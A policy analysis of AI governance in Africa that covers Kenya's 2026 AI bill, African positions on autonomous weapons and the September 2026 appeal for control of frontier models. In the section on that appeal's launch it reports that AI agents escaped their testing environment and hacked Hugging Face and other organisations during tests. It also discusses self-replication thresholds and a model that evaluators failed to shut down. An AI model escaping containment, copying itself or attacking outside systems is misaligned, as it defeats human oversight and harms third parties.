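The second benefit is mostly not new, since the bill tells users of AI to respect the right to human review that already exists under the Data Protection Act. Existing law does have gaps elsewhere. Data protection law covers personal data, so it does little to help when a clinical assistant gives a nurse the wrong dose for a child, or when a model helps a criminal write an attack on a mobile-money operator. A public register would also let journalists and lawyers find systems that they can now only guess exist.

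### Political expression

The bill would make it an offence to use AI to generate or distribute someone's image, voice or likeness without explicit consent, if the content "causes or is likely to cause harm, misinformation, defamation or infringement of privacy". The text does not require any intent, so it is broader than Orembo's description of the offence as covering deepfakes intended to deceive, defame or incite violence. A student who posted an obviously absurd AI picture of the president could be prosecuted on the ground that somebody might believe it.

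Orembo's main objection is therefore even stronger. She points out that the EU exempts evidently satirical work from part of its labelling rules, while Kenya's bill has no exemption for satire. The minister could add one later, since the bill allows regulations on "legitimate uses of image manipulation", but satirists would then depend on the goodwill of a politician they may want to mock. She adds that a government surveillance system and a satirical image could attract the same sentence. The five-million-shilling fine and two-year prison term are maximums, so a judge could treat the two cases very differently, but parliament would have given no guidance on which is worse.

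Recent prosecutions illustrate the concern. Police arrested Benson Ashiko in January 2025 for sharing a post that depicted President Ruto's funeral, and prosecutors charged him with publishing false information. David Mokaya, a university student, faced charges over an AI-generated image of a presidential coffin and won an acquittal only in early 2026. In May 2025, police arrested Rose Njeri, a software developer whose tool helped people email their objections to a finance bill. The state used existing law in all three cases, so Kenya already has ways to punish AI content.

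The offence might not survive a court challenge. In July 2026, Justice Patricia Nyaundi struck down a clause in Kenya's amended cybercrime law that made it a crime to send a communication "likely" to cause someone to commit suicide. HapaKenya's *High Court declares 2 sections of the Cybercrimes Amendment Act as unconstitutional* (2026) reports that she found the standard speculative and too vague for criminal law. The AI bill's phrase "likely to cause harm" is at least as vague, because harm is much less definite than suicide.

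A narrower offence would have a better chance. It could require the prosecutor to prove that the accused intended people to believe the content was real and knew it would cause a specific harm, such as sending voters to the wrong polling station. It would still cover the deepfakes that worry Nyamu's supporters.

### The cost to small developers

HapaKenya's *Kenya's proposed AI Bill is a threat to innovation and freedom* (2026) reports fears that young developers could go to prison over an administrative oversight, while multinationals would pay their lawyers. The record-keeping duty is probably the most serious problem. Many Kenyan start-ups adapt open-weight models from abroad, whose developers often don't publish their training data. The duty would apply to a small company that builds a crop-disease tool on such a model, because agriculture is a critical sector. The company can record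 what farmers type into the tool, but it can't keep records of training data it has never seen.

Other complaints are weaker. HapaKenya reports that critics expect the bill to force start-ups onto local servers, but it only lets the minister make regulations on localisation. Oraro considers the penalties "reasonable and proportionate", though the firm wants clearer definitions of the tiers. The law firm Bowmans is more worried about overreach and legal uncertainty, partly because the bill leaves the detailed classification criteria to later regulations.

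Because of that uncertainty, start-ups don't know whether their products will need an assessment, and human rights groups don't know whether mass surveillance will be illegal. A short list of bans in the law would help both sides of the debate. It would also place little burden on start-ups, because few of them sell crowd-scanning software to the police.

Some critics think the bill requires too little. Mwanaspoti's *Why gaps in AI Bill could expose Kenya to data exploitation risks* reports that analysts see gaps in data sovereignty, liability and local relevance. The bill creates crimes and fines, but no clause lets a patient injured by an AI's advice claim money from the developer or the clinic. Latif (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027*, a legal analysis from the University of Nairobi, identifies overlap with existing laws and regulators as a problem. The AI commissioner,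 the data protection commissioner and the financial regulators could all oversee a lender's scoring software. The bill would let the AI commissioner delegate powers to another regulator, which could reduce the overlap, but it doesn't specify which regulator should act first.

### A bill ahead of the policy

The ICT ministry was already consulting on a national AI policy with KICTAnet, a Kenyan technology policy network, when the bill reached the Senate. Orembo argues that lawmakers should let that process finish, because a senator's own bill may conflict with the government's strategy. She sits on the policy's technical committee, so she knows the process first-hand but also has some stake in it taking priority over the bill.

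The argument is sound for licensing, standards and the division of work between regulators, where two incompatible systems would be hard to undo. It is less persuasive for prohibitions. Parliament doesn't need a national policy on emerging technologies to decide whether the police may use AI to identify peaceful demonstrators, and while it waits, no specific rule governs the practice.

### The committee's report and the second reading

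The Senate's ICT committee tabled its report on 7 October 2026 and recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reports that the committee wanted legislation to wait for the national policy. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reports that the committee also found the penalties too harsh and the compliance duties too heavy for a young industry. Ngugi also mentions fines based on a percentage of turnover, but the bill's text contains only the fixed maximums.

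The committee's concerns about small companies were valid but don't justify abandoning the whole bill. Senators could have lowered the fines, replaced prison with administrative penalties for paperwork offences and exempted small developers from some of the records. None of the committee's reported objections concerns the top tier, and the cost to start-ups is no reason to leave the police free of prohibitions.

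A committee can only advise the full Senate, though several headlines described the bill as rejected. The Senate listed the bill's second reading (the first debate and vote on its general principles) for 26 November. It had published no outcome by 1 December, so it is not known whether senators debated the bill, postponed it or voted it down. In August, Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page on a parliament-tracking website, had shown the bill at the same stage, with no recorded vote. If senators approved the bill at second reading, it would still have to go through a detailed committee stage and a third reading in the Senate.

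### The draft policy and the High Court's deadline

The government's alternative is the draft AI and Other Emerging Technologies Policy of July 2026. *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that ministers still expected at that time to implement AI policy through a dedicated bill and a tighter cybercrime law. The High Court had struck down parts of the cybercrime law days earlier, and the Senate committee recommended against the bill three months later.

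According to Whitehead, the draft provides for a council to oversee the field and would extend Kenyan rules to foreign AI systems whose outputs are used in Kenya. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. For example, the Kenyan rules would apply if a London recruitment firm ran its software on a server in Ireland and sent a Nairobi employer a ranked list of Kenyan applicants, because the employer would use the list in Kenya. The 2026 bill has no equivalent clause, so its effect on foreign developers is uncertain.

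This reach matters for red lines because most of the models they would cover run abroad. But a policy is only a statement of government intent. Parliament would have to turn it into a statute before anyone could be fined, and officials would then need a way to enforce it against a company with no office or assets in the country. Kenyan judges have shown in the content moderation cases that they will hear claims against a foreign company, but collecting a penalty from one would be harder. The rule would work best where a local bank, hospital or employer uses a model's output, because the regulator can order that organisation to stop.

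Another obstacle is that the government has no dedicated budget for AI, as Kihaki reports in *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears*. A new council or commissioner would need one before starting inspections.

The High Court may speed up AI regulation. Whitehead reports that the court has given the state until 13 May 2027, about three months before the general election, to act. That report is the only source for the date. The order resembles what three activists, John Wangai, Anthony Manyara and Peter Agoro, requested in a petition to the High Court in Kerugoya early in 2026, but the connection is unconfirmed.

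The activists argued that the government was threatening constitutional rights by deploying high-risk AI without an adequate legal framework, according to Nation's *Case seeking to compel State to develop AI framework certified urgent*. They asked the court to order the state to produce a policy and a law, and to halt high-risk systems in the meantime. On 5 February, Justice Edward Muriithi refused the immediate halt because it would have had very wide effects and the government had not yet been heard. He treated the case as urgent and set a hearing for 19 February, Nairobi Leo's *Court Issues Fresh Orders Affecting AI Use in Kenya* (2026) reported.

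He was right to be cautious, because Kenyan law did not define "high-risk artificial intelligence systems". An official who received the order would not have known whether to switch off a hospital's scanner software or a tax office's fraud detector. A judge can much more easily prohibit a system when the petition names it, as in the Worldcoin case.

The deadline's effect will depend on exactly what the court ordered. If a policy is enough, the cabinet could comply by adopting the draft, which would not make any AI use illegal. If the court requires a statute, parliament has about five months left, and Nyamu's bill took more than seven to get from publication to a committee report. Lawmakers in a hurry might well revive her bill. If they do, the most valuable addition would be the list of prohibitions it lacks.

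### Prohibitions in other African laws

Data protection laws in other African countries also apply to some uses of AI. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 restricts decisions with legal consequences that rest solely on automated profiling, and Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 gives people a right much like the Kenyan one. Both have exceptions, including for contracts and for decisions that another law permits, so a government can widen the exceptions by passing another law.

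Morocco's 2009 data protection law went further. It barred courts, without exception, from basing any judgment about a person's conduct on automated processing that evaluates aspects of that person's personality. This comes close to the ban on AI deciding criminal sentences that experts discussed in London sixteen years later. The Moroccan provision is also a model for Kenyan drafters, because it specifies the institution and the forbidden act in one sentence and leaves no details for a minister to decide.

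## African positions on autonomous weapons

African governments have written few AI prohibitions into their own laws, but at the United Nations most of them support rules that would ban some autonomous weapons. African states probably have a longer diplomatic record on autonomous weapons than on any of the other five domains behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The issue is also a good test of how far a large majority of governments can get when a few powerful ones object.

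### What a ban would cover

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the weapon relies on sensors and a stored description of its targets, so the person who launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone whose pilot chooses each target remotely is not autonomous in this sense. Autonomous weapons don't have to use AI, though AI can make their behaviour harder to predict.

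Most of the debate is about "meaningful human control". Governments have not agreed on a legal definition, but the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told negotiators in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that a key component is the user's working knowledge of how the system behaves. *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons*, an analysis in allAfrica, adds that a supervisor who can't understand or influence the system offers little protection.

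Suppose an army in the Sahel sends a drone to destroy pickup trucks that carry machine guns. The operator has a fair amount of control if she knows what the software tends to mistake for a gun, limits the search to one empty road for ten minutes and can call the drone back. She has almost no control, even though she launched the drone, if it circles over villages all day and she learns only afterwards what it hit.

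The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand or predict, and those designed or used to attack people. These bans would be red lines, and other autonomous weapons would remain legal under restrictions. The drone over the villages would probably fall under the ban on unpredictable weapons, while the one on the empty road might be lawful because it searches for vehicles and its operator has limited where it can strike.

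### African statements from 2018 to 2026

By 2018, Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Uganda and Zimbabwe supported a ban on autonomous weapons. In *South Africa should lead effort to ban slaughterbots* (University of Pretoria, 2018), the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta urged South Africa to join them. In the 2024 Freetown Communiqué, West African states supported negotiations on binding prohibitions and restrictions. There was also a proposal to bring autonomous weapons under the region's own arms convention.

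The African Union has moved more slowly. In 2025, its Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts on the continent, asked for a common African position and an African charter on AI, as well as governance frameworks that establish meaningful human control. By November 2026, the African Union still had no common position, according to allAfrica.

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. In these talks, a group of government experts has worked since 2024 on a draft text that could become a new protocol. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) declared the draft ready for negotiation on behalf of 39 parties to the convention, of which only Lesotho, Malawi and Sierra Leone were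 African.

African support for binding rules on autonomous weapons became much broader in 2026. In March, the African parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) jointly backed a legally binding instrument, and in September they called the draft "a sufficient foundation for negotiations", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By then, 76 states were ready to negotiate from the draft, and 130 had at some point supported binding rules in general.

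African delegates have had less influence on the wording. Automated Decision Research names 25 countries as the most active speakers at the March session, and none is African. A joint statement reduces the need for each country to speak, but a delegation that says little can't easily defend a clause when Russia or the United States proposes to change it. Tombe and Kilungu write that African policymakers worry about autonomous weapons but mostly discuss them in private. They recommend that the African Union take part in the UN talks.

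Chairing a meeting doesn't necessarily help a country advance its position. Arthur Kafeero of Uganda chaired the convention's annual meeting in November 2025, but Varella (2025) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* that it lasted one day instead of the planned three and dealt mainly with administration.

Kenya has been more prominent in a separate series of summits on the responsible military use of AI. It co-hosted the September 2024 summit in Seoul with South Korea, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. The resulting Blueprint for Action covers military AI in general, not only weapons. It is not legally binding, so it does not restrict which weapons endorsing governments can buy. Co-hosting gave Kenya some influence over the agenda but did not commit it to a ban on autonomous weapons.

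### Votes at the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has considered a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes in October or November, and the full Assembly normally votes again in December. All countries can vote in both.

| Year | Main request | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly | African votes other than yes |
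|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Collect governments' views in a report | 164–5–8 | 152 for | Mali and Niger against in committee |
| 2024 | Hold talks in New York open to all states | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo and Eswatini voted yes only in the full Assembly |
| 2025 | Complete the Geneva draft "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Burundi against in the full Assembly |
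| 2026 | Negotiate rules in Geneva | 163–5–9 | Still to vote on 21 November | Burundi and the Republic of Congo abstained in committee |

No African state abstained in the 2023 committee vote (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*) or in the 2025 vote of the full Assembly (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Kenya did not oppose the resolution either time. The totals in Human Rights Watch (2024) for the December 2024 vote do not show whether any of the 15 abstentions were African.

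Changes in the vote totals are weak evidence that countries changed their positions. In 2025, the number of votes in favour rose by eight between the committee and the full Assembly, but eight more countries took part. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reported that in 2024 five states added yes votes in the full Assembly, four of them African. A small mission may have had no delegate present for the committee vote.

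The more important change is that the first resolution asked for a report, while the 2026 one called for negotiations. Support in the committee still hardly changed. Egypt, Nigeria and Sierra Leone co-sponsored the 2026 text. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* lists 31 sponsors for 2025, of which only Cabo Verde and Sierra Leone are African.

African states have also voted on AI in nuclear command systems, which corresponds to the first example on the Global Call's list. In December 2025, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control of these systems. Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against. Supporting this rule requires very little of African governments because none of them has nuclear weapons, whereas supporting limits on autonomous weapons could one day restrict what their own armies buy.

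### Drones, armed groups and contractors

Drones already kill many African civilians. According to allAfrica, the UN Human Rights Office reported that drones killed more than 1,630 civilians in Sudan between January and October 2026. Both the Sudanese army and its opponents, the Rapid Support Forces, use drones. Earlier drone strikes killed at least 57 civilians in Ethiopia's Tigray region in 2022 and 23 in Somalia in 2024, 14 of them children.

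These deaths show that armies and militias in these wars use drones with too little care for civilians, or too little information about who is on the ground. They are not evidence of harm from autonomous weapons, because people may have chosen every target. Removing the operator's decision would remove one chance to notice a mistake.

Libya is the most cited African example of autonomous weapons use. Tombe and Kilungu write that forces allied with the government in Tripoli deployed the Turkish Kargu-2, which they call a fully autonomous drone, against Khalifa Haftar's forces in 2020. But a drone that can attack without an operator does not always do so, and it is often unclear from public information what role humans played in a particular strike. Tombe and Kilungu acknowledge that semi-autonomous drones, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 that Ethiopia and Mali have used against rebels, are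 more common in Africa.

Armed groups are another concern. Boko Haram, Islamic State West Africa Province and al-Shabaab reportedly get drones through illicit networks and modify them. Kerry Chávez, a political researcher at Texas Tech University, told ISS Today that links to such networks are the best predictor of whether a group starts a drone programme. The UN human rights office warned before the 2026 conference that autonomous weapons that target people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to get unless governments prohibit them.

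Although Al-Shabaab will not obey a treaty, a ban could reduce the number of finished weapons that traffickers can divert or fighters can capture from an army's stores. It would do less about hobby drones fitted with freely available image-recognition software, which a small group could assemble itself. Customs inspections and work against smuggling networks are probably more useful than a treaty against such drones.

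Private military contractors make it harder to hold anyone responsible for harm from autonomous weapons. Mali and the Central African Republic, for example, have used Russian contractors. If a contractor launched an autonomous drone that hit a wedding, the government could blame the contractor, who could blame the software. A treaty would therefore need to make states answerable for their contractors' weapons as well as their own.

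### The military case and the purchases

Some African officials and researchers see autonomous weapons as an opportunity. The Institute for Security Studies' *Is Africa the next frontier for autonomous weapons?* sets out the argument that machines could strike more precisely and would not act out of fatigue, hatred or revenge, so they might reduce the looting, sexual violence and burning of farms that soldiers commit in many wars. *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa*, a study of weapons with autonomous features on the continent, lists better intelligence, fewer military casualties and lower operating costs as further benefits, but also warns of risks to human rights and regional stability. It recommends weighing the risks and benefits instead of rejecting the weapons outright.

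The claim about revenge is only partly convincing. A machine does not hate anyone, but the commander who describes its targets might, and a machine will not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Greater precision also doesn't help if the software has chosen the wrong person, which is a serious risk where fighters wear no uniform. Remotely piloted drones already keep soldiers out of danger, so autonomy mainly adds speed and the ability to continue an attack after the enemy has jammed the radio link.

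Governments also want to avoid dependence on foreign suppliers. At a security conference in Rwanda in 2026, Foreign Minister Olivier Nduhungirehe warned that Africa "cannot afford to fall behind", according to KT Press. Ethiopia and Nigeria are cooperating on African-made drones. Tombe and Kilungu put the market for imported automated weapons at $1 billion, though that figure probably includes many human-controlled systems.

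Buying such equipment can be consistent with supporting a ban. In 2024, the US military tested an autonomous sea drone called Triton in Gabon during an anti-piracy exercise with West African nations. allAfrica reports that it can gather intelligence and carry out countermeasures on its own. Under the Red Cross proposal, a navy could use such a drone to search for pirates, provided a human decided whether to fire on them.

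Whether a buyer can follow such a rule depends on what the manufacturer discloses. allAfrica recommends that purchase contracts require suppliers to disclose how a weapon selects targets and how it performed in tests, and that armies reassess the weapon after each software change. But the delegate of Türkiye, which makes the Bayraktar and Kargu drones, insisted that nothing in the experts' report should require the sharing of source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. An African army might then be unable to find out what its own weapon would mistake for a military target.

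### Why there is still no treaty

The convention's five-yearly review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Before it opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control. No African state joined the proposal, though in September Algeria had called for binding rules on behalf of African countries, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States had suggested a five-year process towards a non-binding text, while campaigners and the Red Cross wanted a treaty within a year.

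The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the parties compromised by agreeing to "develop" an instrument, because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The experts have two years to do this and can recommend making it a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", but the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

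The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that campaigners mainly blamed Russia, which, like the United States, wants more freedom to develop such weapons. Both countries, along with Israel, Belarus and North Korea, had voted against the General Assembly's resolution in October. Their votes could not stop the resolution, but in Geneva any of the five except North Korea, which is not a party to the convention, could block a protocol on its own.

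The need for consensus is only one obstacle. By September 2026, 70 of the convention's parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the draft. That is a majority, but well short of the 86 needed for two-thirds, the usual requirement for adopting a treaty text at an international conference. Supporters could also have negotiated outside the convention, as other governments did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. Most have stayed because the main producers of autonomous weapons take part in its talks, and a rule those producers accept would protect more people.

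A treaty without Russia, the United States or Türkiye would present African states with a difficult choice, because it would restrict the armies of those that joined but leave major foreign suppliers free to sell to those that didn't. An interviewee in Inter Press Service's *Unregulated Autonomous Weapons Systems Pose Risk to Africa* (2024) argues that international law makes it possible to determine accountability whether or not a state has joined a treaty. That is true of the general laws of war, which already apply to autonomous weapons, but a new prohibition would normally bind only the states that accept it.

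Still, such a treaty could protect Africans from their own governments. If Ethiopia or Mali joined, its army could not lawfully use a banned weapon against rebels, no matter who made it. If states wait for consensus, they might eventually bind the suppliers too, but African armies can keep buying these weapons in the meantime. The experts' new mandate lasts until 2028, and Russia and the United States will still be able to block a binding protocol then.

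## African states in the 2026 diplomacy on advanced AI

In September 2026, more than 20 leaders issued an appeal for control of frontier models. Kenya and South Africa were the only African states among the first signatories. The appeal contains no red line, and neither does a similar declaration for which France gathered signatures in November. No African government was among the first to sign the November declaration.

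### New Delhi and Geneva

The India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February was the first large AI meeting of 2026. The hosts built the agenda around spreading the benefits of AI, which is close to what African governments ask for in their own declarations. That focus made the summit a poor place to negotiate bans.

The Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July, was a better opportunity. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had hoped that governments would use it to define red lines. But according to Orembo, the session on safety was about interoperability, or how to make national frameworks compatible, and delegates did not try to define safety. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had made a similar argument when he opened the Dialogue, saying that safety carries over when the technology moves between countries if they agree on how to test systems, measure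 risk and assign responsibility.

Governments can make their frameworks interoperable without agreeing on any prohibition. For example, Kenya and Britain could both accept a test report showing that a model helps with hacking in 2 percent of attempts, and Britain could then allow the model while Kenya bans it. Interoperability would save Kenya from repeating the test, but the two governments would still need to agree on which results are unacceptable before they could share a prohibition.

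Most Global South governments argued about power and capacity instead. Pakistan's delegate objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards, and a South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. That demand is reasonable but too general to negotiate over. A delegation would get further with a specific amendment, such as one requiring companies to test safeguards in the main languages of every region where they sell their models.

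### The launch of the Call for Control

In July, OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed over the summer that some of their models had hacked other organisations during testing. In September, several technology leaders, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, called for slower development.

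Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, responded by launching an appeal on 21 September, the day before the General Assembly's main debate (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories refer to the recent incidents and ask for separate sets of measures from companies, governments and UN member states.

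The launch list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, confirms this total. William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa are the only Africans on the list. Eleven of the countries are European. Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also signed, but no Latin American or Caribbean leader did. The Commission's president signed for the European Union, but the African Union is not on the list.

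The appeal remains open for endorsement, so the launch list doesn't show that the other 52 African states refused. Some may not have known about it in time. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes how a group of Western leaders put the initiative together quickly, partly by text message. Støre recalled that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed to join within ten minutes.

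Still, the two African signatures are significant. Iluobe and Selvan studied African speeches and strategies and found hardly any sustained discussion of advanced systems that escape human control. Two months after they published, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed a text about that danger.

### Mandatory testing

The signatories ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They also want "qualified evaluators" to have enough access to assess the risks.

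It is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. The appeal has no legal force, and it addresses the request to companies, which can't impose a legal duty on themselves. A government would have to require the tests by law, and neither African signatory has such a law. Kenya's AI bill did not require them, and sixteen days after Ruto signed the appeal, a Senate committee recommended dropping the bill.

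The request also doesn't fully address the incidents that prompted it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any deployment, so requiring tests before deployment would not have prevented the attack. A rule on how to run dangerous tests might have, for example by requiring computers with no internet connection. Companies could put such a rule in their safety protocols, but the signatories don't specifically ask for it.

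If "qualified" evaluators must have experience with frontier models before their release, few African teams will qualify, because companies have rarely given them the access they need to gain it. Negotiators could avoid this by qualifying evaluators separately for each kind of test. A team from a Kenyan university may be unable to assess a model's knowledge of pathogens but be better qualified than evaluators in London to judge whether it refuses a dangerous request in Kiswahili.

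The signatories also do not specify what happens when a model fails a test. A company could run every test, publish an alarming result and still release the model without violating the appeal's wording.

### Shared standards and access to expertise

Governments and regional organisations are asked to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.

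This part of the appeal comes closest to what African governments have been asking for. It also gives the African Union a role as a regional organisation, even though the AU didn't sign. But access to trusted evaluation could mean either that Kenya's health ministry receives a summary of tests that somebody else designed, in English, for conditions in rich countries, or that Kenyan evaluators examine the model themselves and add their own prompts. The summary would be much cheaper to provide, and a wealthy signatory could reasonably claim that it had kept its promise by providing one.

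The signatories offer no money or timetable for this access. In Radio Generation's *Kenya joins 20 nations in demanding stronger AI safeguards* (2026), Nick Moes, executive director of The Future Society, welcomed the appeal but said governments would have to commit diplomatic, political and financial resources to act on it. The UN's proposed capacity fund could pay for some of the work.

Shared incident reports may be useful sooner than shared evaluation. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a payments company in Singapore through a flaw in widely used software. If the Singaporean authorities send a report within a day, a mobile-money operator in Nairobi can fix the same flaw before anyone exploits it there. The operator needs someone who can read the report and act on it, but it doesn't need access to the model.

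The signatories do not define "serious." As with severe disasters, a dollar threshold would exclude incidents that badly damage a small economy.

### An institution that convenes states

In their most ambitious request, the signatories ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

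Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal does not create this institution or specify thresholds. Governments would have to negotiate both. Guterres welcomed the proposal.

Suppose governments agree on a threshold for self-replication, which a model crosses if it copies itself to a second machine in more than half of its attempts in a standard test. A developer in California tests a new model, which succeeds in 60 percent of its attempts. The developer or an outside evaluator informs the institution, which convenes a meeting where Kenyan and American diplomats discuss the result. But the text gives them no power to make the developer wait, so the company could release the model while they are still talking.

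A threshold becomes a red line only if crossing it triggers a prohibition that nobody can waive. Under a red line against self-replication, the developer would be in breach if it released a model that could copy itself without authorisation. No meeting would be needed, and governments' opinions of the company or its plans would make no difference.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison slightly overstates the proposal. The agency's inspectors work under binding agreements with the countries they visit, and its board can report a violation to the Security Council, but the appeal's signatories propose neither arrangement.

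The nuclear agency's history is more encouraging, because it began work in 1957, thirteen years before the non-proliferation treaty came into force. An institution can therefore exist before the main prohibitions it helps to enforce. If governments set up an AI institution to write standards and run tests, they could later give it prohibitions to verify. African states would need to be present from the start, because the founding members would probably choose the tests.

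### How close the appeal comes to a red line

The appeal's strongest statement is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". It resembles a red line in having no exceptions, but it states a goal without forbidding a particular act. A developer whose model ignored instructions in one test out of a hundred could still claim that people were in control overall.

Governments could easily turn the sentence into a prohibition by forbidding companies to release any model that evaluators had failed to shut down in a test. This rule would match one of the Global Call's ten examples, and inspectors could check whether companies complied. The signatories of the September appeal chose more general wording, perhaps because they wanted more governments to join.

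The appeal also covers only frontier models, so police cameras and loan scores are outside its scope. The signatories ask countries to develop and use AI in line with international law, which includes human rights treaties, but Kenya and South Africa already have to obey those treaties. Signing required very little of either government. In Orembo's terms, the text is almost entirely about model risk, and the sentence on access for all regions is its main concession to countries that don't build the models.

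Some critics think a new institution would distract from quicker remedies. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, argues that society is losing control of the companies, not of the technology. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions.

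He is right that prosecutors could act much sooner than a UN institution, since a prosecution for the attack on Hugging Face would need no treaty. But Kenya can't start a case in Brussels or Washington, so its citizens would depend on foreign prosecutors to bring one. His proposal is a good reason not to wait for a UN institution, but African governments still have reason to pursue one.

### The United States, China and the Security Council

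The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the September appeal, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Their absence weakens the proposal for an institution more than the small number of African signatures does, because inspectors would have little to verify if they couldn't enter American and Chinese companies' premises. Reporter.gr reports that many analysts think a global standards body would have little effect without support from the American and Chinese governments.

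The American government opposed the idea. On 22 September, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI. A day later, Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, warned the UN against restricting AI with new global governance structures. Støre said he had heard Trump treat victory over China as the only thing that mattered.

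China's government has been less hostile to international institutions, though its insistence on national sovereignty is hard to reconcile with foreign inspections. It has also kept up separate talks with the United States. Senior officials from the two countries met on 20 September, ahead of a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping that week, and discussed a way to communicate about AI concerns.

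Direct talks between the United States and China could produce a limit on frontier models faster than the UN could, and Africans would benefit from a reliable limit. But no African government takes part in these talks, so an African government would need to persuade Washington or Beijing to raise African concerns.

The heads of American AI companies took a different position from their government. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested ways the Security Council could cooperate on AI safety, including an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Unlike the heads of government two days earlier, he proposed a specific red line. The 1975 treaty on biological weapons already forbids its members from developing them by any method, so a new ban would add most if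 it also put duties on AI developers.

The Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September. The Democratic Republic of Congo, Liberia and Somalia hold elected seats on the Council in 2026, so three African governments could support a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons or ask for changes to it. None of the three signed the appeal at its launch, although three other elected members (Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia) did. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a Council resolution, so the Council is unlikely to create an institution that the United States opposes.

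The American government does join AI agreements that serve its economic security. In November, it and nine other governments signed a declaration on protecting the technology, energy and transport networks behind advanced AI, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*. The others were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain; no African state signed. Australia, Singapore and the Emirates had also signed the September appeal, so governments can evidently take part in American supply chains and still support international oversight.

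### Kenya's agreement with Anthropic and its plan on children

Kenya also made its own agreement with an AI developer in late September, when it signed a joint declaration with Anthropic to cooperate on responsible AI, research and applications (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). Days earlier, Anthropic had named Kenya in a report on threats.

Such an agreement could help Kenya in a way the September appeal doesn't, because a developer can give access to its models without waiting for a treaty. If Anthropic let Kenyan evaluators test a model in Kiswahili before release, Kenya would gain some of the access that its membership of the institutes network doesn't provide. But Anthropic could withdraw that access, and Kenya shouldn't rely on one developer for the expertise it needs to regulate all of them.

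Kenya is also planning a declaration on AI safety for children. The subject suits a government that wants to lead on prohibitions. Children's safety is one of the Global Call's six domains, and very few governments would defend AI-generated sexual images of children. Prosecuting the people who make these images also does not require examining a frontier model.

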